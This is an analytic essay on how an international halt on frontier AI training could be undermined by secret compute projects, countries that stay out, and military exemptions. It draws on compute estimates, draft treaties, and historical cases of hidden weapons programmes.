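Going by Epoch AI's figures for Omaha, a secret project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would need about 600 MW for its chips and $23 billion of capital at today's ratios of power and capital to compute. At the ratios expected for 2028, it would need about 220 MW and $8 billion. A single site of either size would be far above the 10 MW line, so the project would need roughly 20 to 60 separate sites to stay below it. If inspectors had just a 1% chance each year of finding any given site, independent of the others, they would have an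 18% chance a year of finding at least one of 20 sites and a 45% chance of finding at least one of 60.

According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, the modellers expect such a project to take more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. One reader calculated from the scenario that the secret project would reach superintelligence in about 2044, whereas without a deal American companies would have reached it in 2031, only a year or so after the pause took full effect. The reader asked why a year's work should take more than ten years, especially when Plan A would make nearly all legal research public. The planners replied that computing power drives progress and the project would have very little. Without a deal, about half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents would go to AI research, which is 200 times what the project would have.

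A simple rule reproduces the planners' answer. If the speed of research rises with the square root of compute, a project with 1/200 of the compute works at about 1/14 of the speed, so it would need 14 years to make one year's progress. Leakage through the secret project alone would then be about 7%. This is a rough reconstruction that leaves out much of the planners' model, and the result depends heavily on the returns to compute. If speed rose with the cube root instead, the same project would need only about six years.

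The planners say their team members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain very uncertain. In their scenario, governments can be very confident by 2040 that no such project exists, largely because of better lie detectors and new ways for AI to verify compliance without exposing private data. The planners think inspectors would very likely find a project of this size even without those tools, but they are less sure of this. They also expect secret projects to be much more dangerous if the deal comes after AI has begun to automate AI research, because less progress would then be needed to reach superintelligence.

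One of the planners thought that a secret project might gain more from a full halt than from Plan A. A hidden project with 100,000 chips would have little advantage while legal developers kept improving their models in monitored data centres. If everyone else stopped for ten years, the same project might find methods 10 to 100 times as efficient and come within a few years of automating AI research. The planner did not think the comparison was obvious either way, but the point is important for a halt because no legal project would be ahead of the secret one.

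### Would cheating be worth it?

In a post by the AI Futures Project, the planners put a secret project's chance of victory in their scenario at under 10%, since it would have to stay hidden and progress fast enough. They conclude that a government would not find the attempt worthwhile. A reader objected that China might value slowing America for its own sake. If so, signing the deal and cheating on it would benefit China even if the secret project failed.

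Other critics thought the planners worried too much. One argued that governments willing to sign such a deal would be afraid of AI themselves, and that only the United States or China could hide 100,000 chips. This critic put the chance that espionage would uncover a secret project at over 70% and expected bombing to follow. The critic also thought most of the chips would break after about five years, which is far from certain. Someone else replied that each government could fear AI and still gain an advantage by going slightly further than the other, so both might agree on a low limit and then break it.

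The reply is persuasive about motives, but the incentive also depends on the chance of being caught and on the penalty. Koopmanschap and Barten analyze detection but not the response to it. The MIRI draft provides for sanctions and, as a last resort, destroying AI infrastructure. A government that expected only a diplomatic protest would accept a much higher chance of being caught.

### Three hidden weapons programmes

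States have hidden large weapons programmes from treaty partners before, and the best-known cases lasted a long time.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its work on biological weapons. Much of it took place in Biopreparat, which passed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, later put its staff at about 30,000. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials raised the outbreak the next year, but the Soviet government blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only in October 1989, 17 years after the signing, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. The convention had no inspectors, so this case shows how long a programme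 can stay secret when only intelligence agencies are looking for it.

Iraq hid a nuclear weapons programme for about nine years despite international inspections. It had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited its declared sites about twice a year. In the early 1980s, after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor, Iraq began secretly developing ways to enrich uranium. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, a complex the inspectors visited, in buildings they had no right to enter. When the air war started in January 1991, American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list, but inspectors later found about twenty. After the war, a defecting engineer described the enrichment equipment, and in June 1991 inspectors photographed Iraqi trucks carrying it away. Iraq had not completed a bomb by the time the programme was discovered.

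Iraq concealed its biological weapons for longer, even though inspectors in the country had far greater powers than before. United Nations inspectors noticed that Iraq had imported tonnes of bacterial growth medium, much more than its hospitals could use. In July 1995, four years after the inspections began, Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive programme. Records from foreign suppliers did much to force the admission. During a halt, chip invoices would help expose secret AI projects in the same way.

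Iran started secret work on uranium enrichment in 1985 and bought centrifuge designs from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. In August 2002, about 17 years after the work began, an exiled opposition group revealed the large plant at Natanz. IAEA inspectors visited in early 2003 and later found particles of highly enriched uranium in their samples. Iran also built a smaller plant inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. American, British and French leaders exposed it in September 2009, about three years after construction started, and said their intelligence services had been watching it. Fordow may have come to light much sooner because Iran was by then under close scrutiny.

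The three main programmes, counting only Iraq's nuclear work, stayed hidden for 17, 9 and 17 years. That is three exposures in 43 years, which gives a crude estimate of about a 7% chance of exposure each year. At that rate, a project would have a 36% chance of staying secret for 14 years. To cut that to 10%, governments would need about a 15% chance of exposing a project each year, twice the historical rate. The critic's 70% chance of discovery, if it refers to a decade, is equivalent to about 11% a year.

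The table below combines the 7% rate with the square-root rule. The 500,000 row shows the planners' branch, and the lowest and highest rows show the ends of their interval. The 1.5 million row is a median that a reader took from the supplement. The planners pointed out that this median does not account for detection.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of world stock, 2029 | Years needed for one year of normal progress | Chance of staying hidden that long |
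|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.1% | 22 | 20% |
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 14 | 36% |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 8 | 56% |
| 2.8 million | 1.4% | 6 | 65% |

The last column is too favourable to the large projects, which would need more sites, staff and electricity than small ones and so would be easier to find. A halt would also bring more scrutiny than the Soviet Union or Iran faced, because chips would be tracked, commercial satellites would be available and inspectors would know what to look for. AI projects would also be harder to hide than laboratories for growing bacteria, which can be small and ordinary, because advanced AI chips come from a handful of known suppliers. These differences should push the rate of exposure above 7%.

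Other factors favour a state that cheats. The historical sample includes only programmes that somebody exposed, so the true detection rate may be lower. Enriching uranium leaves particles that inspectors can collect years later, as they did in Iran, whereas a training run leaves no such residue outside the computers. The Iraqi and Iranian programmes were both discovered before they had produced a weapon, and making bombs in numbers would have taken years more. A finished AI model is a file, which its owners can copy at once and move to any suitable computers. Inspectors who found the data centre after training had finished might not recover every copy.

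### Would spies and whistleblowers be enough?

Human sources provided the decisive information in most of these cases, which is a good argument for relying on them in a halt. A secret AI project would need skilled researchers, and the MIRI draft estimates the technical staff of the top AI companies at only about 5,000, with perhaps a few hundred critical to progress at the frontier. Governments could keep track of that many people and notice if a group of them stopped publishing and changed jobs. Aaron Scher of MIRI also suggests placing auditors inside the companies that used to do frontier research, much as American regulators keep resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. Whistleblowers would have a stronger motive than usual if they believed the project could kill everyone, including their own families.

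Recent leaks about chips support this view. The *New York Times* reported in November 2026 that China's Ministry of State Security had spent at least two years secretly helping Chinese companies obtain advanced chips, through a team that answered directly to the minister. Faisal (2026) notes in *China's Spy Agency Ran a Secret Two-Year Campaign* that the newspaper's sources were current and former security officials in Asia, the United States and Europe. Foreign officials evidently knew a good deal about the programme, even though a highly secretive agency was running it.

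The same story can support the opposite conclusion, since the campaign had run for at least two years before the public heard of it. Tens of thousands of people in the Soviet programme kept quiet or could not get word out. A state can choose loyal staff, isolate them and punish their relatives. AI could also reduce the number of staff who need to know. Scher concedes that verification would be harder once AI systems do much of the research, because there would be fewer people to watch or recruit.

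*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, argues that AI will make technical surveillance cheap and flood intelligence agencies with false information, which would make human sources more important. It adds that counter-intelligence services may use AI to predict where foreign officers will meet their agents. Human sources could therefore become harder to reach as they become more valuable. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without other countries' cooperation. Such methods would help against a state that refused inspections, and the recommendation suggests that existing ones are not yet adequate.

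Intelligence agencies also sometimes report secret programmes that don't exist. In 2002 American agencies judged that Iraq had biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme, partly on the word of an informant who had invented stories about mobile laboratories. The United States and its allies invaded in 2003 and found neither. An informant's false report of a hidden data centre could do similar damage during a halt, particularly under a treaty that allows military strikes. Governments would want physical evidence before acting, but little could be gathered from outside a site below 10 MW.

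A secret project may continue for years after other governments correctly suspect it. American officials suspected the Soviet Union after Sverdlovsk, but they had no right to inspect the plant, and the programme carried on for another decade. The MIRI draft gives inspectors the right to visit suspected sites at short notice, which would let them turn a tip from a spy or whistleblower into evidence much faster. Without that right, a government could keep denying a secret project while continuing to train models.

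## Countries that do not join

A government that never signed the agreement could train models openly in data centres of any size, whereas a secret project must stay small to stay hidden. To surpass the best models from before the halt, the government would need chips, electricity to run them, researchers who know how to train large models, and a good model or published methods to start from.

Outside the United States, only China comes close to having all of these. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) describes China as the only other country with well-funded, highly skilled laboratories trying to reach the frontier, though Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and wants tighter export controls on them. China is short of chips but has plenty of power. Tian and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, expect its huge programme of power-plant building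 to help it narrow the gap with the United States.

### Where the computing power is

Epoch AI estimates from customs data that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but its chips are slower on average. The American share is still rising, and reached 78% of new computing power in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, "US takes over 70% of global AI computing power, widening gap with China"). Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts Europe's share at roughly 5%, measured in electrical power.

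The table below applies these shares to a world stock of 50 million H100-equivalents, a rough figure for the end of 2026. The chip-making countries are Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands.

| Countries bound by the halt | Share of AI compute outside it | H100-equivalents outside it | What outsiders would have |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 28% | 14 million | Chinese laboratories and most chip factories |
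| United States and China | 18% | 9 million | Most chip factories, but no leading laboratory |
| Those two and the chip-making countries | Below 18% | Below 9 million | Existing chips and almost no source of new ones |
| All of these and the rest of Europe | Below 13% | Below 6.5 million | Existing chips, mainly in the Gulf and the rest of Asia |

Adding the chip-making countries would probably not reduce the share of AI compute outside the halt by much. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy 2026), reports that South Korea, for example, has no publicly known major AI cluster. Those countries matter because they could stop outsiders from buying more chips.

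Even 13% of the world's compute is more than eight times the share that Plan A expects inspectors to miss. But it is spread among many countries and owners, and much of it is serving customers. These shares also count chips by location, while a halt might apply to companies as well as territory. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, and some of it is abroad. If American law covered their chips abroad too, less compute would be outside the halt.

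A halt by the United States alone would not cover China, the one country that could soon catch up. MIRI estimated that the nearest Chinese company would need about six months. After that, China would have to advance on its own resources, which are much smaller. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (2026) puts China's AI investment at only 15–20% of the American level. As a crude estimate, the square-root rule from the discussion of secret projects implies that China would advance at about a third of the normal rate with 10% of the world's compute and the same share of it going to research as elsewhere. Leakage from an American halt would be close to zero at first and rise to perhaps 30% a year once Chinese developers passed the frozen frontier.

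If China joined too, the strongest countries outside the halt would be those with money, electricity and chips but little experience of frontier training. The United Arab Emirates is the clearest case. In May 2025 the American government announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and for the import of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year (Egan 2025, *Global Compute and National Security*). Even if each chip counted as only one H100, a single year's imports could complete a training run the size of the largest in 2026 in about eight months. But they would be only about 1% of the world's compute, so the square-root rule implies progress at a tenth of the normal speed, assuming the country could hire people who know how to use the chips.

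### Moving work abroad

The companies and people who had stopped work in a participating country could supply what outsiders lack. How many would move depends partly on how easily they can find data centres elsewhere, and those are spread more evenly than AI chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts data-centre capacity of all kinds at the end of 2026 at 56 gigawatts in the United States, over 24 in China and about 31 in the rest of the world. Most of that capacity was not built for AI, but more is planned. Europe 2031 lists announced projects of a gigawatt or more in the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil totalling almost 24 gigawatts, compared with global AI capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026. Some of these projects will never be built.

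Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled how companies choose a country for a data centre, and found that the speed of getting a site running matters most. A one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, a larger loss than if its electricity price doubled. Their model ranks the United States and the Emirates first, but a one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. Chips make up most of the cost and sell for similar prices everywhere, so a company loses little by building elsewhere. The model covers ordinary commercial delays. A ban on training would be a much stronger reason to leave, unless it also applied to the company's training abroad.

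Customers can move more easily than data centres, because they only have to rent. Chinese companies that could not buy advanced American chips because of export controls have legally rented them in other countries. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, and that Tencent signed a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider for 15,000 chips. According to a *South China Morning Post* estimate that the Russian site ServerNews relayed, Chinese companies were renting the equivalent of about a million H100s abroad by October 2026 and were on course to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The October figure is higher than Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggled chips.

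The American government took four years to close this route. The Commerce Department issued a rule against remote access on 16 November 2026, and the chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP welcomed it as the end of a loophole that China had been "exploiting for years". Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) reports that the rule also requires licences for chip sales to five countries with a high risk of diversion, mostly in Southeast Asia. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement against rentals and smuggling, together with an end to licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, would raise the American lead in compute from 6 to 12 times China's total in 2027. That would mean rentals, smuggling and H200 sales supply roughly half the compute available to Chinese firms. The rule is too new to know whether it works.

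An American developer that could not train at home could use the same rental market during a halt. Governments could respond with rules modelled on export controls, since much of the new capacity belongs to companies they can regulate. Tan notes that the largest American cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. A halt that applied to those companies wherever they operate would close much of the market. Foreign-owned data centres with chips already installed would be harder to control.

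There is less evidence about whether researchers would move. Only a few thousand people work on frontier models, and MIRI worries that even a few of them could give a programme in a country outside the agreement "disproportionate capability". They could make a significant difference in a country such as the Emirates, which lacks experience. Switzerland and Singapore already have the most AI researchers per head, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Moving would be risky for researchers, however, if the coalition treated the work as a crime.

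### Starting from a downloaded model

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, so anyone can download it, run it and train it further. Nobody can recall a model after release. When a halt began, every country would keep the best open-weight model released by then, and countries that did not join would start from that model.

The best open models in 2026 are Chinese, including GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, so the gap between Chinese and American models is a fair guide to the gap between open and closed ones. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the Chinese lag at "several months or more", and Anthropic says at least several months. America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* gives the most specific figure, seven months. The institute is an advocacy group, but its figure is consistent with the other two. The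 lag was shorter in the well-known case of DeepSeek's R1, which came out a little more than four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, and performed about equally well, according to Egan. The gap between open and closed models may now be wider than the gap between the two countries, because Chinese developers have begun to keep their best models to themselves.

A seven-month gap is small once the leaders have stopped. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, or about fivefold in seven months. A country outside the halt with five times the compute used to train the open model could close the gap in one training run. With only the same compute, it would need a fivefold gain in algorithmic efficiency, which would take about 18 months at threefold a year, or longer if the halt slowed research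 everywhere.

Improving a downloaded model takes much less compute than training a new one. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, rented around 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Tan judges that these are enough to fine-tune a frontier model (adapt it with further training) but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. The MIRI draft limits post-training to 10^23 FLOP, but this would not bind countries that do not join. Even if each chip were no faster than an H100, 2,300 of them could perform that many operations in about a day. Anthropic also points out that users of an open-weight model can remove the safeguards that developers build in to make it refuse dangerous requests.

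Outsiders could also distil closed models, many of which would remain on sale during a halt. The America First Policy Institute argues that repeated distillation is a better explanation than independent research for why Chinese models have trailed American ones by a steady margin since early 2025. But Chinese laboratories could also be making their own discoveries a little later, with fewer chips. Developers who had mostly copied would slow down far more at the frozen frontier than those who had mostly done their own research, so the explanation affects how much progress would continue outside a halt.

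Published research would help every country that does not join. Egan cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability halves every eight months, so four years of normal progress would cut it by a factor of 64. Training a model as capable as Grok 4, which took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would then take about 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which 10,000 H100-equivalents could complete in under three weeks. The MIRI draft would therefore forbid publishing research that advances AI towards superintelligence. Plan A would have developers publish nearly everything, which would help researchers check each other's work but would also give the findings to countries that had not joined.

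Governments may have less to worry about from future open models. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, thinks China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain free to download. If so, the open models available at the start of a later halt would be further behind the frontier, though still better than today's.

### What a coalition could do about outsiders

MIRI's agreement is meant to work even if some countries don't join. It relies on its members' control of chips, and MIRI aims for at least as many members as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has. MIRI concedes that a single reckless project outside the agreement could undo everyone else's restraint, and it considers it vital that every country with a large stock of chips join.

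The first tool is an embargo, under which members would refuse to sell AI chips, chip-making machines or key materials to non-parties. Members would also gather their own chips in monitored clusters, where inspectors could check that no outsider was using them remotely. MIRI argues that a coalition of the United States, China and their close allies would make it "virtually impossible" for anyone else to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) describes chip production as the main constraint on the growth of AI compute, so sellers can choose their buyers, which favours an embargo. But an embargo would not affect the chips a country already has, which could number in the millions.

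A halt would also work less well if China stayed out. Export controls have held China back in hardware, but they have not kept its models more than several months behind. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American one. In Rhodium Group's scenario of strict enforcement, the United States has 17 times as much compute as China by 2030 if China's chip factories expand slowly, but only 5 times as much if they expand well. Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia, was among those who argued that tighter controls would speed up China's move towards self-reliance. Anthropic replies that China was already spending heavily on chip-making before the controls began, and that its progress has been poor.

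Embargoes also invite retaliation. When the United States extended its controls to subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, and both governments backed down under a one-year truce. China makes 93% of the world's magnets, which American weapons makers need. Tan expects controls on cloud access to create further problems. Cloud companies would have to check who their customers are, Southeast Asian governments would object to American rules on their soil, and American intelligence agencies could lose a way of seeing what Chinese developers are doing. Egan argues that heavy reliance on restrictions also alienates allies, some of which already want computing power that does not depend on the United States.

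MIRI would therefore pair denial with rewards. Countries that joined could use the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial purposes, and poorer ones would get technical help and a discount on the cost of monitoring. These rewards could attract a government that wants AI for its hospitals and factories, but they offer less to one that wants AI nobody else can switch off, because the supervised clusters would belong to other countries.

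Countries that refused would face bans on their AI services, trade sanctions and visa bans. MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as precedents, but they give mixed support. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions. Foreign governments slowed Iran's nuclear programme by repeatedly sabotaging it, but it survived for decades. Sanctions would probably do more to discourage countries from starting than to stop one that had already decided the benefits outweighed the penalties.

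The draft would also forbid members to help banned research anywhere. It would be unlawful to fund, host, supervise, teach, publish or equip such work, and researchers who moved abroad to continue it would risk arrest. Former AI developers would receive funding for safer work, so foreign governments would have to pay more to recruit them. These rules directly target relocation, but they would also criminalize some teaching and publication in computer science, which scientists would surely resist.

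The last instrument is force. If any country, member or not, credibly moved towards superintelligence, the coalition could escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks, then to seizing or disabling hardware and, in extreme cases, destroying the project. A country that left the agreement would have 12 months to help neutralise its AI clusters and would remain a possible target afterwards. Such threats might deter a small state with one large data centre, but they would be far less credible against a nuclear power. An attack on China's data centres could start the kind of war the agreement is supposed to prevent. MIRI also warns that members might leave the agreement and race a rival's project if they doubted that they could stop it.

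## Military and national-security exemptions

Governments that join a halt might exempt their own defence and national-security work, as laws and treaties often do. Armed forces and intelligence agencies could then go on training models in buildings that inspectors could not enter. Other governments could punish a secret project once they found it, because it would break the agreement, but they would have no such grounds against exempt work. An exempt laboratory would not need to hide, so it could use one large data centre instead of dozens of small ones, hire openly, and start from the best model its country had.

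An exemption might lift the training limits for military work, or keep the limits and relax the inspections. In the second case, a government that exceeded the limits would still be cheating, but other governments would have little chance of proving it.

### What existing AI laws leave out

The best-known exclusion is Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. It exempts AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". *Recital 24*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, confirms that the exemption covers private companies as well as public bodies. A system sold to both an army and a hospital must still comply.

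The exclusion, which negotiators added in the last stage of talks on the Act, may be narrower than it looks. Vogiatzoglou points out in *The AI Act National Security Exception* that EU courts can still review national-security measures that impose duties on private companies in fields touching EU law.

Limiting an exemption to "exclusively" military uses would be a weak safeguard in a halt. A general-purpose model gains military and civilian abilities in the same training run, and its owner can decide later how to use it. A developer could train a model for a defence ministry and then ask to sell it to the public. The AI Act would apply from that point, but the training run would already have advanced the frontier.

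In 2024 the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries, opened an AI convention for signature. The convention does not cover national defence, and countries that join need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, provided they respect international law and democratic institutions. It does not limit how much compute anyone may use for training. Governments insisted on these exclusions from fairly mild rules, so they would probably seek exemptions at least as broad from a halt.

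According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, a U.S. executive order of June 2026 lets the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, judge when a system becomes a "covered frontier model". The developer may then submit the model for review before release. If a halt reused this arrangement, an agency with its own reasons to want stronger models would help decide which ones the limits covered.

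### How the halt proposals treat armed forces

The MIRI draft has no military exemption. Article IV forbids member states from conducting or permitting training runs above the limits, so it binds their armies and intelligence agencies. The treaty's technical body may approve larger runs for uses it considers safe, but the draft's examples are safety evaluations, medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

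Scher and colleagues would instead relax inspections at sensitive sites, which could have more automated monitoring and admit foreign inspectors to fewer areas. They expect some militaries to want no monitoring at all, and they worry that different rules for different sites could look unfair and weaken the agreement.

The draft's rules for medium-sized runs would cause more trouble. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must give written approval for each run above 10^22 FLOP. The operator must first hand over its training code and give the technical body supervised access to its data. An American agency that wanted to train a model on classified intelligence would have to open that intelligence to a body that reports to both Washington and Beijing. The draft would require all access to be logged and would prohibit copying, but both countries' intelligence agencies seem very unlikely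 to agree.

Short-notice inspections under the MIRI draft need a consensus of the Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own bases. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it, and the country facing inspection has no vote. The MIRI draft also allows at most 20 short-notice inspections a year in any one country, by inspectors whom that country has approved.

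Astral Codex Ten's summary of Plan A mentions no military exemption from data-centre audits. The AI Futures Project's demand that research be public would also rule out classified work. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that a shared fear of AI doesn't settle who would inspect infrastructure linked to the military. The two governments would have to negotiate those inspections, and an exemption is the obvious compromise.

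### How much computing an exemption could shelter

The American government has begun to buy AI chips on a large scale. In the spring, the White House approved a secret $9 billion request for chips that intelligence agencies need to run the latest models (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, 2026). The Pentagon asked for $29.5 billion for the 2027 fiscal year to modernise its AI supercomputing (Edwards, *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization*, 2026). Together these sums are less than 6% of the $670 billion that the Carnegie Endowment expects America's biggest technology companies to spend on computing clusters in 2026.

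Epoch AI's Omaha figures imply a cost of about $46,000 per H100-equivalent for a complete data centre. At that price, $9 billion would buy about 200,000 H100-equivalents and $29.5 billion about 640,000. The table below applies the square-root rule to a world stock of 50 million H100-equivalents, half of which would normally go to AI research. It assumes that an exempt programme uses all its chips for frontier work.

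| Chips under the exemption | H100-equivalents | Time for a run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP | Speed of progress, relative to normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agencies' $9 billion | 200,000 | 19 months | 9% |
| The same plus the Pentagon's request | 840,000 | 4.5 months | 18% |
| 5% of American AI compute | 1.8 million | 2 months | 27% |
| 20% of American AI compute | 7.2 million | 16 days | 54% |

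The figures in the first two rows are probably too high. The agencies want most of these chips to run models, for example to analyse satellite images, and chips used that way aren't available for training. Congress may also not grant the whole request, and the world's stock of chips will have grown by the time the money is spent.

The last two rows would apply if the exemption covered contractors. A defence contract could then place a commercial data centre outside the halt without moving any chips. According to Levin's *AI and the DOD*, the Pentagon has agreements to use AI from eight companies on its classified networks: SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Several of them own much of the world's AI compute, and three develop leading models. Pentagon staff and contractors could not use Anthropic's products at the time,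 and the company was suing over the ban. A government that wanted to continue frontier training under an exemption would already have the contracts, security clearances and staff.

The boundary is even less clear in China, where the state promotes "military-civil fusion", a policy of sharing technology between commercial companies and the armed forces. If a halt exempted military work, the government could call almost any large laboratory a defence supplier. bedwards speculates in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that a military complex of about 1,500 acres under construction in Beijing could contain a huge AI data centre. The only evidence is that the site is large, heavily guarded and partly underground, which would also be true of an ordinary command centre. Under an exemption, though, American inspectors would have no right to enter and check.

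### Adapting models and training new ones

Armed forces mostly use models that commercial companies have already trained. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon (Department of War, 2026) ordered its technology office to make vendors' newest models available within 30 days of public release. It made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers and told officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. It also promised more computing power, relying on private investment for much of it. The strategy describes no plan for the Pentagon to build its own frontier model.

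A halt would cut off this supply, because there would be no newer models to deliver. The strategy predicts a long race in military AI and states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Officials who think this way would have a strong incentive to use an exemption to obtain the newer models that the companies could no longer provide.

The Pentagon also plans to train military versions of existing models on classified intelligence, according to The Daily Perspective's *Pentagon's plan to feed classified secrets into AI models* (2026). Previously, such models had only answered questions about secret material. Chinese researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army have done similar work, describing in 2024 a military assistant called ChatBIT that they had adapted from one of Meta's open-weight models. Such training makes a model more useful to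 soldiers but adds little to its general ability, so it would add little to leakage.

Longer post-training, however, can raise general ability, and it uses the same chips and much of the same code. An inspector told only that a site was "adapting" a model could not tell whether the work was a routine update or an attempt to raise general ability without knowing the amount of compute. With 200,000 H100-equivalents, a run would reach the MIRI draft's limit on post-training in about 17 minutes. At a site that size, the length of the run distinguishes a permitted update from a serious attempt to pass the frontier.

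### What states did with earlier exemptions

Nuclear safeguards contain the closest parallel. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains that countries without nuclear weapons declare all their nuclear material, and that inspectors regularly check that none has gone into bombs. The standard safeguards agreement lets a country withdraw material from inspection for a military use that the treaty does not ban, which in practice means fuel for submarine reactors. The country must tell the IAEA how much it withdraws and promise not to make weapons from it, but the agency has no right to approve the military project or learn its secrets.

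No country has used the clause in more than 50 years. Canada considered buying nuclear submarines in the late 1980s but decided against it. Iranian officials have mentioned submarines as a possible reason for enriching uranium further, and Australia and Brazil, which both plan nuclear-powered submarines, have opened talks with the IAEA about how the clause would work. The fact that no country has abused the clause is only mildly reassuring for a halt, because very few countries without nuclear weapons have wanted nuclear submarines, while most large armed forces already want better AI.

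The Biological Weapons Convention shows how hard it is to enforce a ban that exempts certain purposes. It allows members to keep dangerous germs in quantities they can justify for protective or peaceful uses, such as testing vaccines. In September 2001, the *New York Times* revealed that American agencies had secretly built a replica of a Soviet germ bomblet and a small germ factory, and planned to make a strain of anthrax that might resist vaccines. The government called the work defensive. Critics replied that the convention bans devices for delivering germs whatever their purpose. The convention had no inspectors who could settle the dispute. Lawful medical and protective research also helped disguise the Soviet germ-weapons programme, which went far beyond what the convention allowed.

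The United States and the Soviet Union made heavy use of a gap they had left in a nuclear test ban. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that in early 1963 they disagreed about how many on-site inspections each side would accept per year under a ban on all tests. The Americans wanted seven and the Soviets offered three. Because they could not agree, the treaty they signed that summer banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Both countries carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. The ban greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did not stop them from developing new warheads.

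A military exemption from a halt looks more like the exemption for underground nuclear tests than the one for nuclear submarine fuel, because the two countries with the strongest AI industries would both have a use for it from the first day, and each would suspect the other of using it.

### Would a halt be better with an exemption?

The main argument for an exemption is that the great powers may not join without one. Scher and colleagues accept that countries with large armed forces will join only if the agreement serves their security interests. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, and most of the world still joined. If the alternative is no halt, even the table's 54% would be better than normal progress.

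That argument is weaker if the exemption encourages governments to race. Each would have to assume that its rivals' closed sites were working at full capacity, and would respond by putting more of its own chips under the exemption. Progress would then move from companies, which publish at least some of what they do, to agencies that publish almost nothing, and very few outsiders would be able to notice an accident. The Brennan Center, a legal institute in New York, reports that even Congress often lacks basic information about the AI systems the Pentagon is adopting.

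Relaxing inspections is easier to defend than relaxing limits, because inspectors can learn something about a data centre without seeing its data. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, at least with 2025 methods. Scher and colleagues suggest fitting slow network cables so that chips can run models but cannot easily train large ones. An inspector could check the cables and measure the site's power use and heat without reading classified files. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires operators to switch off any chips that nobody can verify.

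The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules for sensitive sites go further. The host may cover equipment, shut down computers and limit inspectors to a few rooms that they choose at random, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to address their concerns in other ways. A data centre could follow similar rules, but if its computers were switched off, inspectors would learn little about recent training.

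Better tools might remove some of the need for access. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford study, concludes that with serious effort countries could verify compliance with rules on data centres within a few years, partly by installing special-purpose monitoring hardware. David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, judges in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that such tools are not ready, so a treaty signed today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Companies could recover from a few years of losses, but a military that depended on AI to plan operations would be very reluctant to switch it off.

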